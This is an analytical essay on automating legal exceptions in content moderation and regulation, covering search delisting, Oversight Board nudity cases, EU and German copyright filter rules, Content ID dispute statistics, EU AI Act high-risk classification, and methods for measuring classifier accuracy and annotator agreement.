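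The steps before and after the weighing are the easiest to automate. A web form collects the requester's name, the page addresses and the reasons, and once a reviewer approves a request, software hides the link in searches for that name. Software could also check whether a page still exists and still mentions the requester. The weighing is harder to automate, partly because the public interest in a page can change. A 2011 report of a shopkeeper's bankruptcy may be of no public interest in 2025 but matter a great deal in 2026, when she runs for city treasurer.

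The Court has made one factor, accuracy, easier to assess by changing who must prove it. In *TU and RE v Google* (2022), it held that a requester who disputes a page's accuracy must supply evidence that the information is manifestly inaccurate, and that the search engine does not have to investigate the facts itself. This turns an open-ended inquiry into something closer to a document check, which a reviewer (or eventually a language model) can do much faster. The rule disadvantages people who are telling the truth but can't document it.

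### Nudity, satire and newsworthiness

Platforms write exceptions into their own rules too. In October 2020 a user in Brazil posted a pink image on Instagram for "Pink October", a breast cancer awareness campaign, with photographs of symptoms, some of which showed nipples. Meta's automated systems removed the post for nudity, although the company's rules expressly allowed nudity for breast cancer awareness. Meta restored the post after the Oversight Board, the body it created to review its moderation decisions, took up the case. The Board's decision, *Breast cancer symptoms and nudity*, overturned the original removal.

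This exception needed hardly any weighing because the title on the image gave its purpose in Portuguese, but the software didn't use the title. Meta's *Enabling Users to Raise Awareness for Breast Cancer* reports that from July 2021, Instagram got better at recognizing breast cancer context from text and sent more of these posts to human reviewers. In 30 days of early 2023, the change contributed to 2,500 additional posts going to human review that the system would previously have removed. That is an improvement, though the figure doesn't show how many of those posts the reviewers kept up, or how many similar ones the software still missed.

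Meta's automated system or its reviewers certainly missed some kinds of case. Meta's *Breast Cancer Awareness Content Bundle* (2025) concerns fifteen more posts that the company had initially removed under the same nudity policy, including illustrations of symptoms, pictures of mastectomy scars and nipple tattoos, and personal accounts of treatment. Because the Board selected these posts, they can't be used to estimate an error rate, but they do suggest that better handling of text on images isn't enough to apply the whole exception correctly.

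In September 2022 the Board decided the Colombian police cartoon case. A Facebook user had posted a cartoon of the national police crest in which three officers beat a figure on the ground. Sixteen months later Meta removed it because it matched an image in a bank of forbidden content. A reviewer had wrongly added the cartoon to the bank, and the matching software removed it wherever it appeared. Of the people who lost the image this way, 215 appealed and 98% of them won, yet Meta left the cartoon in the bank until the Board took the case. As in Glawischnig-Piesczek, the matching works only as well as the first judgment, and someone has to use successful appeals to correct the bank.

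Neither case required much balancing, but Meta's newsworthiness allowance does. Under it, Meta leaves up content that breaks its rules if the public interest outweighs the risk of harm. Front-line moderators can't grant the allowance. They or others have to refer the post to specialists, who consider such things as whether the country is at war or holding an election. Meta reported only 68 allowances for the year to June 2022, across services with billions of users, so the exception made no practical difference to nearly all posts.

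More recent practice seems to rely less on case-by-case balancing by specialists. *The New York Times* reported in June 2025 that YouTube had told moderators to leave up videos in the public interest if no more than half of the content broke its rules, up from a quarter. Moderators can apply that test quickly, but the proportion of a video that breaks the rules has little to do with its news value. A ten-second clip of a politician's slur may be newsworthy throughout. Meta announced in January 2025 that it would wait for user reports before acting on less severe violations, and that it had begun using language models for a second opinion before some removals. Waiting for reports is a crude way to protect exceptions, since it keeps software from wrongly removing educational pictures that nobody has reported.

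### Filters that must spare lawful uploads

Copyright law is much more specific about how platforms must handle exceptions. Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive makes large sharing platforms liable for their users' uploads unless they make "best efforts" to get licences and to keep out works that rightholders have identified. Poland asked the Court of Justice to annul the central part of this regime, arguing that platforms would have to filter every upload and that a lawful video might lose its news value before anyone corrected a wrongful block.

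In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court of Justice of the EU accepted that the EU copyright directive requires platforms to use automatic filters, depending on the volume and type of uploads. Neither the EU institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative at the hearing. The Court therefore found that the directive limits freedom of expression, but upheld it because of its safeguards.

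The most important safeguard is that a platform need only make its best efforts to block infringing works, while its duty not to block lawful ones "prescribes a specific result to be achieved". The Court also repeated its earlier view that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful content. It applied the limit from Glawischnig-Piesczek, under which a platform can't be required to block an upload if that would mean independently assessing the content, including any copyright exceptions. Users must be able to complain when their videos are blocked or removed, and a person must review the complaint.

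The Court therefore expects filters to leave doubtful uploads alone, not to recognise parody, which would be much harder. Filters still need some way to tell which uploads are doubtful, and the judges left that to the member states and the platforms.

### One clip through the German limits

Germany's solution took effect in August 2021. GEMA's *Urheberrechts-Diensteanbieter-Gesetz* (2021), the text of the statute as a German music collecting society publishes it, contains a presumption that software can largely check. The law presumes an upload lawful if it meets three conditions:

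1. It contains less than half of somebody else's work (pictures are exempt from this limit).
2. It combines that material with other content.
3. The use is "minor", or the user has marked it as legally permitted.

A use is minor if it takes up to 15 seconds of a film, 15 seconds of a soundtrack, 160 characters of a text or 125 kilobytes of an image, and either serves no commercial purpose or brings in only insignificant income.

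Suppose a woman in Cologne uploads a 70-second video making fun of the city's plans for a tram tunnel. It includes 12 seconds of a two-hour disaster film, with 12 seconds of the film's three-minute theme song playing underneath, and the filter matches both. The law presumes the video lawful because each excerpt is under 15 seconds and less than half of the original work, the other 58 seconds are her own, and she earns nothing from it. The platform must publish the video and tell the rightholder, who can complain. An impartial person then has to decide the complaint within a week, and the video stays up in the meantime.

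Small changes to the clip produce different results:

| Change | Result |
| --- | --- |
| She uses 20 seconds of film and song | The use is no longer minor. Before blocking it at upload, the platform must inform her and let her mark the use as permitted. If she does, the video stays up. |
| She uses 20 seconds, and the filter finds the match only after upload | The video counts as presumptively lawful for 48 hours even if she marks nothing. |
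| She uses 12 seconds of a 20-second advertisement | She has used more than half of the work, so the presumption fails, and marking the video doesn't restore it. |
| She uses 12 seconds of a football match during its live broadcast | The presumption doesn't apply if the rightholder has asked for blocking and supplied the necessary details. |
| Her channel earns a substantial income | The use isn't minor, so she has to mark it. |

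The numerical limits only determine whether the tram video stays online while someone checks whether it is a parody. A 12-second excerpt can infringe copyright, and a parody of a complete 20-second advertisement may be lawful. The composers' association ECSA points out that the minor-use rule applies only to online platforms and isn't part of the Copyright Act, so the woman couldn't rely on it if she put the same video on her own website.

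The presumption is also partly vague. The statute gives no figure for "insignificant income", and a filter that analyzes only the video has no access to the uploader's accounts. The platform could use its own advertising data, but that would miss any money a sponsor pays the uploader directly.

The law divides the burden of a wrong presumption. Platforms pay authors for presumptively lawful uses. Users aren't liable for minor uses while a complaint is pending, but those who mark a longer excerpt as permitted can be. Anyone who repeatedly marks uses falsely temporarily loses the ability to mark them. A trusted rightholder can have a video blocked immediately if a person has checked it and its continued availability would seriously damage sales.

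### What counts as pastiche

Quotation and parody have long been part of copyright law, but the meaning of "pastiche" was unsettled until recently. The leading case concerns about two seconds of rhythm from Kraftwerk's 1977 track "Metall auf Metall", which the producers of the 1997 song "Nur mir" copied and looped. The litigation has lasted more than twenty years.

On 14 April 2026, the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a pastiche evokes an existing work, differs noticeably from it, and uses some of its protected elements in a recognisable artistic or creative dialogue (*The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for 'pastiche'*, 2026). Open imitation of a style, tribute, and humorous or critical engagement qualify, but plagiarism and hidden imitation don't. The Court added that the exception doesn't cover every creative reuse, and left the German Federal Court of Justice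 to decide the "Nur mir" case.

The ruling helps automation in one respect. Nobody has to establish what the musician intended, which can't be read from a file, because it is enough that a person familiar with the original would recognise the pastiche. But the test requires an observer who knows the earlier work, and many moderators have never heard "Metall auf Metall". A language model that can process audio and has information about both songs might do better. It would still have to distinguish a dialogue from mere borrowing, and the Court's definition leaves much room for disagreement about that. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *All you need is dialogue* notes that commentators have celebrated the judgment as a victory for artistic reuse.

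The two-second sample also shows that length has little to do with the legal question. Under the German limits, a hobbyist's video with that sample would qualify as a minor use, but a commercial release with the same music would have to rely on the user's marking.

### Content ID and the limits of matching

YouTube's Content ID handles far more cases than any of these legal procedures. Approved rightholders supply reference files, and software compares uploads with them. When it finds a match, it applies the policy the rightholder chose in advance, which may be to block the video, track its audience, or leave it up and take the advertising revenue. The system detects copying, so an uploader who thinks an exception applies has to say so in a dispute.

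TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* gives the latest counts from YouTube's transparency report. Only 4,454 rightholders actively used the system, but they made 2,502,941,368 claims, 14% more than in 2024. They chose to take the revenue in over 90% of cases. Uploaders disputed 12,840,608 claims, or 0.51% of the total, and won 67.42% of the disputes.

That works out at about 8.7 million successful disputes, or roughly one claim in 290, but this is not a reliable measure of the error rate. It may understate errors, because many uploaders may not bother to dispute a claim over a video that earns nothing, or may be afraid to. It may also overstate them, because a claim lapses if the rightholder doesn't respond within 30 days, so an uploader can win without anybody judging the use lawful. Kluwer Copyright Blog's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*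 took the 3.7 million disputes from the first half of 2021 as evidence that overblocking is real. Those also came to about 0.5% of claims. The share of claims disputed has barely changed while the number of claims has risen sharply, so it may reflect how often people complain more than how often the software is wrong.

A better way to measure errors is to upload videos whose correct answer is known. In *Out of Tune*, Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert did this with several thousand private uploads. The system flagged 45% of the videos it should have left alone and failed to flag 45% of those it should have caught. The researchers found the technology advanced and blamed the errors on the arrangements around it, including "copyright trolls" who claim music they have no right to, and access rules that favour the major labels. The 45% rates apply to the test uploads and don't mean that nearly half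 of all YouTube claims are wrong. The test compared flags with the copyright status of the music, so it didn't measure errors about parody or quotation, which would be additional.

Letting the rightholder take a video's revenue instead of blocking it softens many of these errors, because the video stays visible during the dispute. This option isn't always available. According to *Learn about copyright claims*, YouTube blocks Shorts between one and three minutes long that have an active claim, whatever policy the rightholder chose. The 70-second tram video would fall under this rule if the rightholder claimed the song, and blocking it in Germany would conflict with the statutory presumption. Claims over AI-generated likenesses have no revenue option either. Rijo (2026), in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos*, reports that since August 2026 uploaders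 can dispute such a claim on any of four grounds.

### A number, a reviewer, or a delay

A platform that can't automate the weighing can use a numerical safe harbour, send possible exceptions to a person, or keep the content up until somebody has reviewed it. Germany's statute combines all three for copyright.

A numerical safe harbour costs little to apply, and users can check it before they upload. It is better for a legislature to set the number publicly in a statute than for an engineer to set it in a configuration file. The main objection is that the number measures the wrong thing. It protects 14 seconds of lazy copying but gives no help to a brilliant parody that needs the whole song. People may also come to treat 15 seconds as the legal maximum and stop making longer videos that would have been lawful. The design needs a quantity that at least roughly tracks harm. Length does that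 for copyright, since few people watch a 12-second excerpt instead of buying the film. It is hard to think of an equivalent for delisting or medical nudity.

Sending possible exceptions to a person lets someone weigh them, and the Instagram repair is decent evidence that this saves posts. But the software first has to detect that an exception might apply. If it searches for the words "breast cancer", a picture of a mastectomy scar with no caption never reaches the reviewer. The number of cases is also a problem. If YouTube sent 1% of its 2025 Content ID claims to people who spent five minutes on each, they would need about 2.1 million hours, or a full year's work for some 1,200 employees. Google could afford that, but a small competitor couldn't. Five minutes is also very little time for a question like the one about "Nur mir". Language models could do the first sorting more cheaply than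 people and with more context than a keyword filter, so this design should improve faster than the other two.

Keeping content up until review protects speech that loses its value with time, such as the news Poland was worried about. It also gives complainants a reason to be careful, since a baseless claim alone no longer removes anything. American law currently does much less to discourage such claims. Gedlu (2026), in *Court Rules Against Citizen Journalists in DMCA Takedown Case*, reports that a federal court in Massachusetts allowed copyright holders to send takedown notices based on a subjective belief of infringement, even an unreasonable and self-serving one. Gedlu writes for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which represents the losing news channel and plans to appeal.

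The case against this design is strongest when harm happens quickly. A week online does far more damage to someone whose intimate photographs are circulating than to the owner of an old film. Football leagues sell almost nothing but the live match, which is why the German presumption doesn't protect excerpts during the broadcast. Delisting already follows this design, since search engines normally keep the link in the results while they consider the request. The person waiting is the one whose privacy is at stake, so a review backlog has the same effect as deciding in favour of the public's access.

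## Deciding whether an AI system is "high-risk" under EU law

The EU's AI Act also has an exception that requires weighing, and the company that benefits from it decides whether it applies. The company has to determine whether its AI system is "high-risk". The provider of a high-risk system (roughly, whoever develops it and sells it under their own name) must manage its risks, check its training data, keep logs, write technical documentation and allow for human oversight, among other duties. Most of these duties don't apply to other systems.

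### The steps of Article 6

The first way an AI system can be high-risk under Article 6 is through product safety law. The system must be a product covered by one of the EU laws listed in Annex I, such as those on lifts or medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. That law must also require an outside body to assess the product before sale.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, rewrote the definition of "safety component" because the term had caused confusion. The new definition took effect on 27 July 2026. A component now counts if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure would endanger them. Software used solely for non-safety purposes such as convenience, performance or quality control doesn't count, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. For example, software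 that shortens waiting times by predicting which floor will call a lift next is a safety component if a fault in it could move the lift while the doors are open, even though its purpose is to improve performance. An engineer has to work out whether that can happen.

The second route is the Annex III list, which besides employment and credit covers areas such as biometrics, education, policing, migration and the courts. The exception for listed systems that pose no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making", is in Article 6(3). It applies to a system that does at least one of four limited jobs:

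- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of something a person has already done.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and isn't meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper human review.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment that Annex III covers.

A system on the list that profiles people is always high-risk, even if it does one of these jobs. The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation or reliability.

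### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company sells a tool that reads CVs, compares them with a job description and gives each applicant a score from 0 to 100. Recruiters see the applicants ranked by score.

| Question | Answer for this tool | What needs judgment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Is it an AI system? | Yes, if it learned from data how to score CVs | Whether a simpler tool that follows fixed rules falls outside the Act |
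| Does the Act ban it? | No | Whether an added feature, such as reading emotions in video interviews, would change that |
| Does the product route apply? | No, because Annex I doesn't cover recruitment software | Very little here, but a lot for medical or industrial software |
| Is its use in Annex III? | Yes, under recruitment and selection | What the provider intends the tool to do |
| Does it do one of the four limited jobs? | Arguably, as preparation for the recruiter's decision | Whether the ranking materially influences who gets an interview |
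| Does it profile people? | Yes, because it evaluates how well each person would do the job | Whether an output evaluates a person or only records facts |

The tool is therefore high-risk, and the European Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software as an example. Because of the profiling rule, the seller can't avoid this classification by arguing that the ranking is only preparatory and the recruiter makes the decision. Without that rule, the seller would have to know how recruiters use the ranking to apply the exception properly, and it can influence that use but not control it. If 400 people apply and the recruiter reads only the top 30 CVs, for example, the tool has in effect rejected 370 people. It is therefore quicker to ask about profiling before examining the four limited jobs.

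The answer is less clear for stripped-down versions of the tool, which differ by only a small software update. A version that only removes duplicate applications and converts CVs to a common format performs a narrow procedural task, and the Act's recitals use finding duplicates as an example. A version that labels applicants "strong communicator" evaluates them and is profiling. A version that extracts each person's years of experience and hides anyone with fewer than five falls between the two. Copying a fact and applying the recruiter's rule sounds procedural, but Annex III specifically mentions filtering job applications, and a lawyer could argue that the filter evaluates people.

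### Who classifies, and what a "no" is worth

The provider classifies its own system, and no authority has to approve the classification before the system goes on sale. The classification depends heavily on the system's intended purpose, which the Act takes from the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation. Another company can become the provider by putting its own name on a high-risk system, or by changing a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer who sets up a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants may therefore take on the provider's duties, perhaps without realising it.

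A provider that relies on the Article 6(3) exception must write down its assessment before the system goes on the market and give it to national authorities on request. It must also register the system in an EU database and name the condition it relies on. The entry was supposed to briefly summarize the provider's grounds, but the European Union deleted that requirement in July 2026 to reduce costs. Official supervision loses little, because an authority can still ask for the full assessment. But a rejected applicant or a journalist will be able to see that the provider claims the exception but not why, which seems a large loss of transparency for saving the provider a paragraph of writing. A provider that decides its system isn't on the Annex III list at all doesn't have to register anything, so the public may never find out that it made a classification decision.

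A provider avoids a lot of work if its system is not high-risk. *Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) tests TERE4AI, an open source tool that classifies a system and generates the requirements that follow. TERE4AI produced 126 requirements from 24 articles of the Act for a résumé-ranking system. That isn't a legal count of duties, because the total depends on how the software divides them up, but it gives an idea of the work involved.

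The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm, but the Commission gave no method for calculating it in either its 2021 impact assessment or its 2025 guidelines. In *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call the likely result "risk hacking", in which a provider picks whichever method gives the lowest risk.

Providers have a lot of freedom in how they estimate the probability of harm. Suppose a tool that routes benefit applications sends one in 10,000 to the wrong office, so that the applicant gets paid late. The probability of harm per application is 0.01%, which sounds negligible. But if agencies use the tool for two million applications a year, about 200 people get paid late, and it is practically certain that the tool will harm someone. A provider that never tracks misrouted applications could even estimate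 the probability as zero because it has observed no harm.

The provider must also choose how to combine probability and severity. If it multiplies them, a very serious but rare harm can come out as a small risk. Gasiola and colleagues argue that severity comes first under the Act, because Annex III lists uses with potentially serious effects and a low probability matters only afterwards, under the exception. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations of probability, which would make it harder for a provider to rely on whichever one suits it, but would be expensive for a small company.

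Their argument is about incentives, and there is no evidence yet of how often providers will behave this way. Providers also have reasons to classify their systems correctly. An authority can fine a provider for misclassifying a system to avoid the rules, and a cautious employer may refuse to buy a recruitment tool sold as exempt. For tools that score people, the profiling rule already blocks the easiest way to avoid the high-risk category. I expect providers to do more of their creative classification when they describe a tool's purpose than when they calculate its risk, because the description determines whether the system is on the list at all.

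### Later dates and draft guidance

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The European Union postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Annex III list and to 2 August 2028 for those on the product route, mainly because the supporting standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and didn't publish the first harmonised standard, on quality management, until October 2026.

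The postponement comes with a grace period. If a provider lawfully puts a system on the market before the relevant date, it can keep selling that system without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A company with a borderline recruitment tool therefore has a good reason to launch it before December 2027.

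Guidance on classification is late too. Article 6(5) required the Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by 2 February 2026, but it published a draft on 19 May. The draft shows how the Commission reads Article 6, though even final guidelines don't bind the courts. The final text may differ from the draft, so anyone classifying a system should check whether the Commission has adopted it.

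### How well people classify systems

In 2023, before the Act was final, appliedAI, a German organisation that promotes business use of AI, assessed 106 business systems against the draft. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and couldn't clearly classify the other 40%. Legislators have changed the text a good deal since then, so these figures are mostly of historical interest.

In *Self-Service or Not?*, Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025) studied how practitioners cope with the final Act. They built a web tool that turns the Act into a decision tree, and 78 employees of a global company used it. The researchers watched 11 of them classify their own AI projects, and the other 67 worked alone while the tool logged their actions.

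Twenty-one of those 67 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the product route question, which requires knowing whether any of about twenty EU product laws calls for an outside assessment. The observed group also struggled with "safety component" and with the definition of an AI system. Some misclassified their system because they considered how it might be misused instead of what they intended it for. Only half of those who answered a follow-up survey felt confident classifying systems with the tool alone.

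Participants looked most often at definitions and worked examples, and links to the legal text helped least. That supports publishing a catalogue of classified examples, as Schnitzer and colleagues recommend. The study doesn't report an accuracy rate, so it's unclear how often people got the right answer. All the participants worked for one large industrial company, so the study hardly covers recruitment tools and credit scoring.

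### How well software classifies them

Davvetas, Papademas and colleagues (2026) do report accuracy in *AI Act Evaluation Benchmark*. They drew flowcharts of the Act's rules and used them to write a prompt for each of four risk levels. With these prompts, they had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b generate 339 short descriptions of AI systems. A smaller model from Mistral, given relevant articles of the Act, then classified each description by risk level.

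| Level | Test cases | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prohibited | 70 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| High-risk | 86 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Limited | 84 | 0.51 | 0.88 |
| Minimal | 99 | 0.97 | 0.29 |

The model found about 76 of the 86 high-risk systems and wrongly flagged about 17 others. That is decent for a small model, but at a company where only 50 of 1,000 systems were high-risk, the same error rates would reduce precision to about 41%.

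The model did badly on the lower risk levels. It recognised only about 29 of the 99 minimal-risk systems and put most of the rest in "limited". Part of the problem is how the benchmark defines "limited". The Act doesn't use "limited risk" as a legal category. The label usually refers to systems with transparency duties under Article 50, such as chatbots. These systems can also be high-risk, but the benchmark allows only one label per system. It also ties the "limited" level to Article 10, which sets data requirements for high-risk systems.

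The test cases are also easier than real ones. The first model had the answer before it wrote each description, so the description probably contains strong clues, while a real provider has to classify a product described in marketing material. Davvetas and colleagues acknowledge that legal experts still need to validate the cases. The correct category is doubtful for some, such as a system that manipulates social media content to influence voters, which might be high-risk or prohibited.

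*Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (Virgolin, Haszprunar and Regenold, 2026) describes a 2026 competition, run by the consultancy regenold, that put 110 open-ended questions about the EU AI Act to five purpose-built assistants and three general-purpose systems. People wrote or reviewed the questions. With one attempt each, the systems answered between 63% and 90% of them fully correctly. The best purpose-built assistant scored 90.3%, and GPT-5.5 with a basic search of the Act's text scored 89.4%, so specialist products added very little accuracy. The two leading assistants won overall mainly because their answers were more concise and cited the Act more precisely.

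The systems most often failed two questions about the Annex III exception. One asked whether a system that structures or deduplicates information for a listed use is high-risk. The answer key required a clear "no" and counted "not necessarily" as wrong, so the systems failed 45 of 48 gradings. But "not necessarily" is arguably better, because a system that structures CVs by grading the applicants would be profiling them. The other question was about detecting decision-making patterns, where the exception depends on how the system relates to the human assessment. Virgolin and colleagues accept that these failures may partly reflect the question writer's preference. A person checked 50 of the automated gradings and agreed with all of them, but that shows only that the grader followed the key.

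The TERE4AI study also asked five AI ethics experts, none of them lawyers, to classify two open source projects. One project ranks résumés, and all five experts considered it high-risk, as TERE4AI did. The other outlines organs in medical scans and predicts body statistics. TERE4AI treated those predictions as biometric categorisation and therefore classified the project as high-risk. Three experts agreed that it was high-risk, one thought it was prohibited and one couldn't tell.

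The experts saw TERE4AI's answer before giving theirs, which weakens their agreement on the résumé tool as evidence. Their disagreement on the scanning tool is more informative. Two experts said the documentation didn't support applying the biometric rule, and it may make more sense to ask whether the tool is a medical device, which would put it on the product route. TERE4AI also found only six of the 44 facts it looks for in the case of the résumé tool, and five for the scanning tool. A provider would know many of the missing facts, so a classifier that interviews the provider should do better than one that reads a project's public files.

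No court has ruled on what counts as high-risk, and one is unlikely to before the rules start to apply. Until one does, these tests can only measure whether a person or a model agrees with somebody's reading of Article 6. They can catch a model that overlooks the profiling rule, but they can't settle whether hiding applicants with under five years' experience counts as profiling. If the Court of Justice interprets profiling broadly, some answers the competition marked wrong will be right.

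## Making reference labels and measuring accuracy

Section 130 has decades of German case law behind it, unlike the AI Act's high-risk rules, but that case law doesn't provide a test set. To measure a classifier's precision and recall on a thousand posts, a team needs a correct answer for each post, and only a court can give an authoritative one. Courts see almost none of the posts that platforms handle, take years to decide the ones they do see, and may disagree, as the first court and the appeal court did in the Russmedia case. Everyone who tests a legal classifier therefore uses a substitute for court rulings.

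### Substitutes for a court

Lay annotators are cheap, but they know little law, and even with the yes/no questions of Zufall and colleagues they didn't reach the experts' level of agreement on section 130. For "manifestly illegal" content, though, laypeople may be a better source of labels than lawyers, because the test in recital 63 is what is evident to a layperson. A team could show each post to ten people for a few seconds and count how many find it plainly illegal. Someone would still have to check the law, since people can be sure that a lawful post is a crime.

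Lawyers can disagree about how the law applies to a case, as the annotators in the study by Korre and colleagues often did. The experts who labelled the Zufall posts agreed well, but those posts were invented and may be clearer than real ones. Agreement among lawyers also doesn't prove that their labels are correct. Two lawyers who learned section 130 from the same commentary will tend to give the same answer, even where a court would reject the commentary.

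Platforms' past moderation decisions are free and plentiful, but they often don't show whether a post was illegal. HIIG's *Counting without accountability?* (2025) explains that platforms check user reports against their own rules first. If a post breaks those rules and the platform deletes it worldwide, nobody checks whether it was illegal, even if the user reported it as illegal. A model trained on such removals learns to detect violations of the platform's rules.

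Official decisions apply the law, but they vary with the official. In *Refugee Roulette* (2007), Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag found that Colombian asylum seekers in the Miami immigration court had a 5% chance of success before one judge and an 88% chance before another. A classifier trained on that court's records would learn a blend of the two judges' standards that neither judge would accept as the law.

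Appeal outcomes are useful as reference labels because somebody has looked at the case twice, but they cover only the cases people choose to appeal. In late 2024, Meta's actions against nudity roughly doubled within a quarter to 66.6 million, and successful appeals more than doubled while total appeals stayed level. Davy, in *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency*, takes this as a sign that Meta was wrongly removing more posts. But we can't calculate precision from these figures, because many people with a good case never appeal, and some groups are more willing to appeal than others.

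A language-model judge can label a million posts overnight, but it may make the same mistakes as the classifier it is supposed to check. If both label offensive but legal posts as illegal, the test will count those errors as correct answers.

Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that AI tools would help measure how much violating content is on its services, starting with the next reports. It then reported in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) that the prevalence of nudity on Facebook had fallen from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits language models that closed gaps in enforcement. That may well be right, but the measuring method was due to change at the same time, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the fall came from better removal.

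The best approach is probably to have lawyers carefully label a few hundred cases, then use those labels to check how reliable the cheaper ones are.

### Calculating Cohen's kappa

Suppose two lawyers label the same 100 reported comments under section 130:

| | Lawyer B: illegal | Lawyer B: lawful | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lawyer A: illegal | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Lawyer A: lawful | 4 | 76 | 80 |
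| Total | 16 | 84 | 100 |

They agree on 88 comments. That sounds good, but most comments are lawful, so two people who handed out labels at random would also agree often. If A calls 20% illegal and B 16%, chance alone makes them agree on "illegal" 0.20 × 0.16 = 3.2% of the time and on "lawful" 0.80 × 0.84 = 67.2% of the time, or 70.4% in total. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance, divided by the most there could be:

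(0.88 − 0.704) ÷ (1 − 0.704) = 0.59

This counts as "moderate" on conventional scales, although the cut-offs are arbitrary. Kappa also depends on the base rate. If each lawyer had called half the comments illegal and they had still agreed on 88, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.76. Comparing kappas from datasets with different shares of illegal posts is therefore risky, and a team should publish the whole table alongside kappa. The table also shows that the lawyers agreed on only 12 of the 24 comments that at least one of them called illegal.

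### Keeping disputed cases apart

Teams often remove disagreements between annotators before they test a classifier. Some drop the disputed cases, which makes the test easier. Von Cossel, for example, dropped the 132 posts in 1,000 on which the lay annotators had disagreed. Others take a majority vote, which makes a 2–1 split look the same as a unanimous answer.

It is more informative to report the disputed cases as a group of their own. Suppose a classifier flags 11 of the 12 comments that both lawyers called illegal, 8 of the 12 they disputed, and 4 of the 76 that both called lawful. Its scores depend heavily on what happens to the disputed dozen:

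| Disputed comments | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Left out | 11 of 15 (73%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |
| Counted as illegal | 19 of 23 (83%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| Counted as lawful | 11 of 23 (48%) | 11 of 12 (92%) |

The right row depends on the question the team chose at the start. A comment that two lawyers disagree about clearly qualifies if the label means "a lawyer should look at this", so precision is 83%. It hardly qualifies if the label means "manifestly illegal", and precision is then 48%.

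### Models that disagree with themselves and each other

Language models can also answer the same legal question differently on different occasions. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) drew 500 questions from real court cases and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5, leading models of the time, which party should win. The models sometimes changed their answer to the same question, even with the randomness setting at zero. Wording matters too. Command R+ often contradicted itself when Ludwig and colleagues asked about free speech and incitement separately.

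Newer models may give more consistent verdicts. A team can check this by running every test case ten times, with the prompt reworded in ways that shouldn't matter, and reporting how often the verdict changes. A model that gives the same verdict every time can still be wrong.

There is usually no single best trained model. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) describes how slightly different choices of data, settings or model type produce many models that are about equally accurate overall but decide individual cases differently. Researchers call this predictive multiplicity.

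Two versions of a recruitment tool that each misclassify 50 of 1,000 applicants are both 95% accurate. They agree about every applicant if they misclassify the same 50 people, but they disagree about 100 applicants if they misclassify entirely different people. Whether one of those 100 gets an interview then depends on which version the seller shipped.

Frohnapfel and colleagues propose that providers retrain a model several times, keep the versions with similar overall accuracy, and measure how much they disagree about each person. Employers and other users would get this information and could give the disputed cases more attention. They argue that the AI Act requires providers to document accuracy for specific persons as well as for whole datasets. That reading is open to doubt because the Act mentions persons together with groups, and a provider could argue that separate figures for, say,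 older applicants are enough. The technical proposal is good even if the legal argument fails, since it needs extra training runs but no new labels. Some teams wouldn't even need the extra runs. The winning GermEval entry, for example, took a majority vote among nine classifiers, so its team could look for the cases decided 5–4.

Agreement between models, like agreement between lawyers, does not prove that a label is correct. Models trained on the same labels learn the same errors, and they may all give the same label to a post on which the law is unsettled.

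### What "accuracy" means in the law

Article 15 of the DSA requires platforms to report "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation tools. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024) point out in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* that "accuracy" is an open-textured term. In statistics it means the share of all answers that are correct, which is nearly useless when violations are rare. If one upload in a thousand is illegal, a classifier that never flags anything is 99.9% accurate. Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026) give the example in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* of a skin cancer app advertised as 99.8% accurate. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that an app that always answered "no melanoma" could be about as accurate.

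Wei and colleagues argued that platforms should report precision and recall. Each false positive interferes with somebody's freedom of expression, and each false negative leaves, for example, a discriminatory post online, so the two measures show how a platform has balanced the rights at stake. In its reporting template, which Lexaris reproduces, the European Commission now lists accuracy, precision and recall, and asks the largest platforms to report figures for each official EU language.

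The template doesn't specify who decides whether a removal was correct, or what content the platform should test on. Platforms explain their method in a text box of up to 5,000 characters. The instructions also call for all three measures "for automatically removed content", which makes sense only for precision. Recall depends on the posts a tool missed, which are not among those it removed, so a platform has to choose a wider set of posts to calculate it.

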